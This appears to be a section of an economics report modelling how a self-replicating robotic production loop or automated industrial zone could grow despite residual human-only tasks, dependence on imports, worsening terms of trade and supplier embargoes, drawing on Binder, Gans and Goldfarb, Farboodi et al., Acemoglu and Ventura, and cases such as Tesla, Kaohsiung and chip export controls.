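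Tesla retreated from automation in only a few places. Stamping, welding, painting and battery pack assembly remained highly automated, and final assembly made up only about 3 percent of the car's cost, excluding components. Most of the machines that failed also predate robots that learn from demonstrations, so their failure is weak evidence of what robots can do now. The case is more useful for showing how a few unreliable steps can hold back an entire factory. People filled the gap within months, which would be harder in a self-replication loop with few spare workers.

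### Cables and work done by touch

A wire harness is the bundle of cables that connects the electrical parts of a car or machine. Workers still assemble nearly all harnesses by hand. Machines can cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness, and laboratory robots are only beginning to push single wires into clamps. Cables have no fixed shape, and their movement is hard to predict.

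Wiring harnesses are still assembled by hand partly for economic reasons. Almost every harness design is different, so a machine built for one may have little other use, and manufacturers can hire people cheaply. Today's manual assembly is therefore weak evidence that robots could never do the work. AI models that predict motion from video may help with the physical difficulty of assembly. Nearly every robot, vehicle and machine tool needs wiring, so the amount of this work would grow with the output of the self-replication loop.

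Binder's list of the hardest tasks includes handling cables and other soft materials, the most dexterous kinds of manipulation, and pushing hard without a firm base. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free, but a robot could brace itself by clamping onto the structure or a heavy cart. Binder considers tasks done out of sight the hardest to automate, such as connecting a plug behind a flange or fitting a screw inside a cabinet, because today's grippers have so little sense of touch.

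Binder guesses that if everything had to run without people today, with an AI that can already do most remote work, a few percent of tasks would be impossible for the available robots and a larger share would be possible but awkward. If "a few percent" means 2 percent of labour, output could grow 50-fold before the self-replication loop ran short of human workers. At 5 percent, it could grow 20-fold. These limits are only 1.3 doublings apart, so even a rough guess is useful. However, the guess is about the share of tasks, which may differ from the share of working hours.

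Robots may not need human-like hands for most of the remaining tasks. Binder points out that people with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable, can farm, weld and do construction work. This shows how much a crude gripper can do when guided by good judgement. But these people also feel the hook's pull through their harness and shoulder, and they choose jobs that suit them.

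### Designing the task away

The cheapest solution is to change the product so that nobody has to do the task, as Tesla did with its mats. The company credits simpler design with making more automation possible on the Model 3. It says final assembly has fewer than 50 steps, about 70 percent fewer than on a conventional line. Having fewer variants also reduces the number of rare tasks, and the Model 3 has one standard body frame, compared with more than 80 for the Model S. Its wiring harness has half the mass of an average one.

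Designers could plan a loop's equipment the same way. Binder suggests replaceable modules and prefabrication, which move repairs and wiring into a workshop, and connectors made for machines, like those that remotely operated vehicles use on the seabed. Pins guide the module into position, so the robot doesn't have to align it by feel. If designers also leave cable routes open, nobody has to thread wires through a conduit.

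These changes have drawbacks. Connectors add weight and can fail, and Tesla simplified its car partly by using fewer of them. Replacing a whole module because of one bad component also requires a larger stock of spares.

Repairs to old equipment are harder to automate because its designers expected a person to do them. Suppose a $1 million machine needs 50 hours of manual repairs a year. At $30 an hour, the repairs cost only $1,500, so the owner has no reason to rebuild or scrap the machine. If a shortage of workers raised wages a hundredfold, the repairs would cost $150,000 a year, and replacing the machine might be worthwhile.

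A fast-growing loop can scrap equipment without much delay. If it doubles every year, losing a tenth of all its equipment sets it back by about two months. That estimate doesn't apply to scarce machines. If the loop had only a few lithography machines, for example, it would have to keep repairing them by hand.

Keeping the old equipment doesn't limit growth for long, provided that robots can maintain everything new. After five doublings, the original equipment makes up only 3 percent of the total. It needs no more human repairers than before, so their labour per unit of output has fallen by 97 percent. This part of the residual share halves automatically whenever output doubles.

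### Why firms automate tasks in bundles

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, explain why firms often depart from the task model, which implies that they automate one type of task after another, from the most common to the rarest. In their model, a product's quality depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task can spoil the whole product. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

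In an invented example, a worker divides the day equally among three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. The product is worth $1,000 multiplied by all three qualities. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.5 and costs $100 a day.

| Machines | Quality of the three tasks | Value of the product | Value after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | $37 | $37 |
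| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | $125 | $25 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | $250 | $50 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | $125 | −$175 |

Buying one machine lowers the firm's profit but buying two raises it, so the firm automates two tasks at once or none. After automating two, it keeps the worker for the last task, because the worker now does that task twice as well as a machine could. Replacing the worker too would raise profit only if the wage were more than $225 a day. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation for this reason.

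*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for bundling. If an AI does several consecutive steps, a person can check the final result instead of each step. Suppose a job has ten steps, each check takes three minutes, and the AI repeats any work that fails. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, checking every step takes 33 minutes on average and checking only the end takes 9. At 70 percent, checking every step takes 43 minutes and checking only the end takes 106, because the AI has to repeat the whole job so often. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore make it worthwhile to automate the whole sequence.

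When the steps before and after are automated, a firm may use AI even for a step that a person would do better, to avoid handing the work to that person and back. A few manual steps scattered through a process can also discourage the firm from automating the steps between them. Demirer and colleagues find both patterns in data on which work tasks people already use AI for. The data come mostly from tasks done on computers, but the reasoning also applies to a production line where robots have to stop for a person.

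*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, adds that workers may keep doing tasks a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at related ones. A technician who runs a machine every day may be quicker to diagnose its faults. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks would add little output, and automating the rest would add more.

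Because tasks are bundled, the share of work that people do is a poor guide to how soon they will stop doing it. That share may hardly change for years while machines improve, then fall sharply once they can take over a whole group of tasks.

### Data from production

Production can help automate the remaining tasks by generating training data. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every unit of a task performed adds to the data about that task. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where *D* is the accumulated data and η is between 0 and 1, so each additional unit of data raises productivity by less than the one before. Firms assign each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper.

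If the number of machines stays constant and tasks are not too easy to substitute for one another, people's share of tasks eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1 − η)), where *t* is time. The paper's simulations set η to 0.2, which makes the exponent −1/4. At that rate, halving the human share takes another 15 years if the process has run for one year, and another 150 years if it has run for ten. In one simulation, automation slows progressively once machines do about 95 percent of tasks.

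The result is very different if the economy keeps building machines. When all tasks are alike, the model's equations imply:

human tasks / machine tasks = work capacity of people / work capacity of machines

If the number of machines doubles every year, this ratio halves every year even without new data. Doubling the data as well makes each machine about 15 percent more productive, so the machines' total capacity grows 2.3-fold. Farboodi and colleagues show that the economy then reaches full automation and unlimited output in a finite time.

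No real economy can produce infinite output, but the model shows when the residual share could keep up with growth. It assumes that machines could do every task at some cost, and that people keep some tasks only because machines are still too scarce or inefficient. Building more machines solves that problem. But neither more machines nor a million recordings of failed attempts will help a robot with no sense of touch connect a plug it can't see.

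The data must also be relevant to the tasks that remain. In the model, automation eventually reaches every task if data from each task helps automate every other, even indirectly, but this can take a long time. If data from software tasks mainly improves other software tasks, those tasks become very productive and more of the machines go to them. The rest of the economy may then automate later than it would have if software had improved more slowly.

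### When the residual share can halve with each doubling

A production loop with a fixed human workforce can keep doubling only if the share of work that still needs people halves each time. Growth helps because it increases the amount of every kind of work, which makes rarer tasks worth automating. The telephone company AT&T took most of a century to replace its switchboard operators with automatic exchanges. The exchanges paid for themselves only in larger markets, so they spread as service areas grew and the technology improved.

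In the model with a million types of task, suppose a firm automates a type once there is enough of that work to repay a fixed development cost. Each doubling of output then doubles the number of types worth automating. Because of how the work is distributed, each doubling reduces the share of work not yet automated by about 4.8 percentage points.

A loop that starts with 1,000 task types automated reduces its residual share far too slowly. The share falls from 48 to 43 percent in the first doubling, when it needs to fall to 24 to keep the number of workers constant. Before this loop runs out of rare tasks, it needs about 50 times as many workers as it started with. A loop that starts with 256,000 types automated has a residual share of 9.5 percent, which the next doubling cuts to less than 5, so it never needs more workers than it has at the start. Both loops follow the same rule for automating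 tasks, but the first gets stuck and the second reaches full automation because the second loop's robots could do over 90 percent of the work from the start.

The first loop might still become fully automated. Wages would rise as workers became scarce, so firms would automate tasks earlier than this rule implies, and robots that could apply what they learned from one task to others would reduce the development cost. The second loop could still fall short of full automation if new kinds of task kept appearing, since every new machine design creates some, including designs meant to get around a shortage. A loop that repeats a few standard designs would add fewer new tasks, and its robots would have more time to learn them.

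The residual share doesn't have to fall steadily, either. Many of the hardest tasks have the same obstacle, so one good touch sensor might make thousands of rare jobs possible for robots at once. If the residual share is 3 percent and workers can switch to the remaining jobs, there are about five doublings in which to develop that sensor.

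## An automated industrial zone that trades with the human-run economy

A production loop can use human labor indirectly by buying goods that people make elsewhere. An *automated zone* is a mostly robotic industrial area that buys from the surrounding human-run economy what it cannot make itself. It might trade metal and machines for chips and precision gears. Trade lets the zone grow long before it can make everything it needs, as long as outside suppliers are able and willing to provide the rest.

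### Ten doublings on imported parts

Suppose a zone starts with 0.1 percent of the outside economy's output and imports goods worth 5 percent of its own output. Its imports are then only 0.005 percent of outside output. If the outside economy stays the same size, the zone's output will about match it after ten doublings, and the zone's imports will then take about 5 percent of outside output.

Paying for these imports slows the zone only a little if they take a small share of its output. The two-good economy of metal and machines grew at 0.7 a year when it made everything itself. If it must export 5 percent of its machines to pay for an imported part, growth falls to 0.65 and the doubling time rises by about a month. If it must export 20 percent, growth falls to 0.5. At 50 percent, growth falls to 0.2, for a doubling time of three and a half years. A zone with poor closure can therefore still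 grow, but it spends much of what it could have reinvested on imports.

As the zone grows, the size of the outside economy also starts to matter. The last column of the table measures closure by value and assumes that the outside economy can spare at most 5 percent of its output for the zone.

| Doublings | Zone's output relative to outside output | Imports as a share of outside output, at 5% of the zone's output | Closure needed |
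|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.005% | None |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.16% | None |
| 7 | 13% | 0.64% | 61% |
| 10 | 102% | 5.1% | 95% |
| 12 | 4.1 times | 20% | 98.8% |
| 14 | 16 times | 82% | 99.7% |

For the first five doublings, the zone can import as much as it can afford. After the tenth, the imported share of its inputs has to halve with each doubling, just as the residual share must when the workforce is fixed.

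Shortages of particular goods can limit the zone much earlier than these totals suggest, because a growing zone buys far more machine parts for its size than the outside economy does. If it starts by buying 2 percent of the world's precision gears, and gear makers cannot expand, it uses the whole supply after 5.6 doublings. At that point it is only a twentieth as large as the outside economy, and its total imports are 0.25 percent of outside output. The zone needs to make its own gears by then, although the table suggests that it could still import nearly everything.

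### How quickly a real zone found local suppliers

Taiwan opened an export-processing zone in Kaohsiung in December 1966, where foreign firms assembled goods such as electronics and clothing. Until 1986 they had to export everything they made. According to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Export Processing Zones* (2016), only 2.1 percent of the inputs shipped into the zone in 1967 came from Taiwan. That share reached 17 percent by 1973 and 33 percent in the 1980s. Employment in Taiwan's zones grew 13-fold between late 1967 and 1976, doubling about every two and a half years.

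Kaohsiung is only a partial comparison, because people did the work and the local inputs came from Taiwanese firms outside the zone. Those firms learned to supply the zone, but the zone itself became no more self-sufficient. Still, the figures show that an industrial area can grow quickly while buying nearly all its inputs from abroad. They also show that a rising local share can do little to relieve a shortage. Between 1967 and 1973, the local share of inputs rose eightfold, but the foreign share fell only from 97.9 to 83 percent. A zone that has outgrown its suppliers would need the foreign share to halve each time the zone doubled in size.

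Local supply doesn't necessarily develop. UNIDO's *Export Processing Zones in Transition* (1988), a United Nations study of South Korea's zones, observes that most such zones around the world lacked supply links with their host economies. Academics quoted by AmCham Taiwan say that Taiwan and South Korea had an advantage because their light industries were already fairly well developed. An automated zone could build the missing industries itself, but somebody would have to decide to do so while imports were still cheaper.

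### Starting with outside investment

A new zone has little to export, so investors have to pay for its first machines. Binder models this with a zone that reinvests all its output and also receives a constant flow of investment from outside. Let *K* be the zone's capital, *g* its von Neumann growth rate, *Y* the yearly output of the outside economy, and *s* the share of that output that goes into the zone. The zone's capital then grows each year by its own reinvestment plus the inflow:

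dK/dt = gK + sY

To solve this, add the constant *sY*/*g* to *K*. The sum grows at exactly the rate *g*, because *g*(*K* + *sY*/*g*) equals *gK* + *sY*. If the zone starts with no capital, the sum starts at *sY*/*g*, so:

K(t) = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The zone's output matches the outside economy's when its capital reaches *cY*, where *c* is the capital needed per unit of yearly output. That happens after:

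T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s)

The table gives this time for *c* = 3, which is roughly right for a rich country.

| Share of outside output invested in the zone | Years to match the outside economy, *g* = 0.6 | Years, *g* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 22.7 |

Binder reports about five years for the first row and about twelve for the last. Binder treats 13 percent as a rough upper bound because the United States now spends about that share of its output on buildings, equipment and housing. Cutting investment 130-fold adds only eight years at the higher growth rate.

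The investment share matters so little because the zone soon grows mainly by its own reinvestment. By the formula, whatever the share, reinvestment equals outside investment after one doubling time, or 1.2 years when *g* is 0.6. If investors put in 1 percent of outside output and stopped after three years, the zone would match the outside economy less than four months later than if they had continued. Cutting the share tenfold delays that point by about ln(10)/*g* years, or 3.8, which is the time the zone needs to grow tenfold by itself.

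However, like Binder's growth rates, this model assumes full closure. Outside investment lets a closed zone exist sooner, but it can't substitute for a part that the zone will always have to import.

If imported parts must instead make up 5 percent of all new capital, and the zone gets them only through outside investment of 1 percent of *Y* a year, it can add at most 20 percent of *Y* in new capital a year. It reaches that limit after about five years, and then grows by a constant amount each year instead of compounding. It matches the outside economy after about 18 years instead of 8.7, and would take longer if it also had to replace parts that wear out. In this version the investment share matters a great deal, because doubling it doubles the limit.

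The zone could ease the limit by exporting machines to pay for more parts. The number of parts it can buy depends on the value of its exports.

### When exports get cheaper and imports get dearer

A zone's *terms of trade* are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. As the zone grows, it has to find buyers for more machines, which lowers the price it gets for them. It also bids against other customers for chips and skilled labour, which raises the price it pays. If the terms of trade fall by half, the zone has to export twice as many machines for each imported chip.

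Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, show how falling export prices can hold back a fast-growing country. In their model, each country makes different goods and needs those made by the others. A country that accumulates capital faster than the rest sells more of its goods at lower prices, which reduces the return on investment there. Its extra demand for other countries' goods raises the return on investment abroad. Even a small amount of trade eventually brings all the countries to the same growth rate, whereas without trade their growth rates would differ permanently. Using data from real countries, Acemoglu and Ventura estimate that growth one percentage point faster is associated with a 0.6 percentage point worsening in the terms of trade.

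If the same relationship held for an automated zone, each doubling would reduce its terms of trade by about a third. The table applies this to the two-good economy, with imports initially costing 5 percent of output. In the middle columns, each machine needs a fixed amount of imports. In the last column, the zone can substitute its own goods for imports with an elasticity of one, as in Acemoglu and Ventura's model, so imports always take 5 percent of its spending.

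| Doublings | Terms of trade | Import bill, fixed needs | Growth rate, fixed needs | Growth rate, elasticity of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 11% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 26% | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 61% | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.02 | – | Stopped | 0.49 |

With fixed needs, growth stops after about 6.3 doublings, when the zone is less than a tenth as large as the outside economy. Plenty of imports are still available, but the zone can't earn enough to pay for them. With an elasticity of one, the zone is still doubling about every 17 months after ten doublings. Its growth will eventually fall to the outside economy's rate in that case too, but not for a very long time.

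These figures probably overstate the problem for a young zone. The estimate comes from countries whose growth rates differed by a few percentage points, so applying it to a zone that doubles every year is a large extrapolation. A zone with 0.1 percent of world output can also sell many kinds of goods without affecting any price much. Its terms of trade would worsen more once it became a major supplier of particular machines.

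Higher import prices also give the zone a reason to make more for itself. A gear industry that isn't worth building when imported gears cost $100 each may be worth building when they cost $800. Rising prices can therefore increase closure without anyone planning it, provided that robots can make the part.

### Automation in two-country models

The terms of trade can also move against the human-run economy. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models a rich region and a poor one, with robots that easily replace workers. Wages are higher in the rich region, so its firms use more robots and gain more when robots improve. Investors also move capital to the rich region to build more robots, which temporarily lowers output in the poor one.

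In one version of the model, robots replace only unskilled labour, and the poor region specialises in goods that require a lot of it. Better robots make those goods cheaper, which worsens the poor region's terms of trade and can permanently reduce its output.

Which side gains therefore depends on what each sells. People outside the zone will get lower prices for goods that robots can also make and higher prices for the few inputs that the zone can't make. A human-run economy that mostly assembles furniture could do badly while one that makes lithography machines does very well, even if the zone buys from both.

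In *Automation and Growth Patterns in an Open Economy*, Momoda, Ogawa and Shimizu (2024) study two countries that make the same good, so terms of trade play no role. Robots can move freely between the countries, but workers can't. If robots are productive enough, the country where they work best approaches full automation and grows forever. The other country's output stops growing because its robot owners earn more by sending their robots abroad.

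The people of the second country are still better off than they would be without international investment, because they can own part of the leading country's growing economy. Suppose robots return 10 percent a year in the leading country and 8 percent in the second, and that wear and people's impatience to consume together subtract 5 percentage points. Consumption in the second country then grows at 5 percent a year if its people can invest abroad and at 3 percent if they can't. People who own no robots wouldn't share in this growth, but the model doesn't include them because it gives each country a single representative household.

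Momoda and colleagues also find that growth in the number of robots is associated with faster economic growth in countries that already have many robots per worker, but not in other countries. This fits the model, but no economy in the data, which run from 1994 to 2019, was close to fully automated. The model also assumes that robots could do every task, so it shows where a complete loop would grow but is of little use for studying one that lacks a part.

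### Financial independence

An automated zone can stop needing outside funding long before it can make all the goods it needs. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines *breakaway* as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI workers can pay for all the investment that continued automation requires. Until then, automation depends partly on human workers' savings, even as it reduces their wages.

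For example, suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 50 go to human workers and 50 to the owners of machines and AI systems, and continued automation requires 25 units of investment. If the owners save 60 percent of their income, they provide 30 units, and the economy has reached breakaway even though workers still earn half of all income. If the owners save 40 percent, they provide 20 units, and workers' savings have to cover the other 5.

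Breakaway can therefore happen before automation is complete. The next step of automation can bring it closer even while reducing output, because that step also moves income from workers to the owners of machines. In the example, where owners save 40 percent of their income, suppose output falls to 98 but the owners' income rises to 65. They now save 26 units, which is enough if the required investment is still 25.

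But in Edhan and Hellman's model, anyone with enough money can buy what automation requires. A zone that reached financial breakaway would no longer depend on investors, but it would still depend on suppliers. It could have far more savings than it needs and still be unable to buy a lithography machine because ASML has sold every one it can make.

### When suppliers stop selling

Suppliers may also refuse to sell for political reasons. Binder expects an automated economy to bring great military power, which gives rival governments a motive to cut off its imports. The effect of the Nexperia dispute on Honda suggests that a zone that is 95 percent closed could then lose most of its production.

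A stockpile of imported goods would not protect a growing zone for long. To keep doubling every year for five years without imports, the zone would need a stockpile that would last about 45 years at its present rate of use. If it stopped growing when the imports stopped, it would need only five years' worth.

Recent export controls give some evidence of how long it takes to replace a lost input. The fastest response is to find a version that the rules still allow. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of leading AI chips to China. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a version with slower links between chips, which stayed legal until the United States tightened the rules a year later. This response works only if the seller wants to keep selling and the rules still allow a usable version.

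Redesigning a product takes longer. In 2010, during a dispute over a collision at sea, China held back shipments of rare earths to Japan for about two months. Japanese manufacturers then worked to reduce their use of the scarcest ones. Six years after the dispute, Honda began selling a hybrid car whose motor magnets contained no heavy rare earths such as dysprosium. Japan also financed mining in Australia, but more than a decade later it still bought roughly 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 percent.

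That effort did not protect other countries. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because of the resulting shortage, and Elon Musk said the controls had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot. Most buyers could do little but wait for licences.

The slowest response is to copy the supplier. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was supplying 7-nanometre processors for a Huawei phone, about five years after TSMC began mass production at that level. SMIC made them without EUV, using older DUV machines bought abroad. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, which could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

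These cases suggest that a zone might need anywhere from a month to more than a decade to replace an input. A loop that doubles every year would miss six doublings if a redesign took six years and the loop could not grow in the meantime. AI engineers and robotic factories might do the work much faster than Honda or SMIC. But a zone that lost all its suppliers at once would have a harder task than Japan, which could resume buying rare earths after two months, or China, which could still buy many foreign chip tools.

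The number of suppliers also affects how well a cutoff works. Binder argues that stopping an industrial explosion would be very hard, because if one country forbids it, another can host the factories and collect the profits. That argument is strong for the location of factories and for inputs that many countries make, but weaker for inputs with a single source. For example, only a few governments had to agree to restrict chipmaking tools. The United States restricted sales of American tools in 2022, but it also needed the Netherlands and Japan to add their own controls in 2023, because their companies made many of the other tools that advanced chip plants need.

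A zone is probably most vulnerable to having its imports cut off in the middle of its growth. A very small zone needs so few outside parts that it can stockpile them or buy them through other countries, and a zone that makes all its own parts needs none. A mid-sized zone buys too much to go unnoticed. It may have some protection if the outside economy relies on its cheap machines, because a government that cut off its imports could lose access to those machines.

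The owners of a zone could also reduce the danger by making risky imports inside the zone before this becomes profitable. If the two-good economy made its missing part at three times the import price, the part's cost would rise from 5 to 15 percent of output. The economy's doubling time would rise by about ten weeks, which is short compared with the several years it could lose to an embargo. This would be possible only if its robots could make the part.
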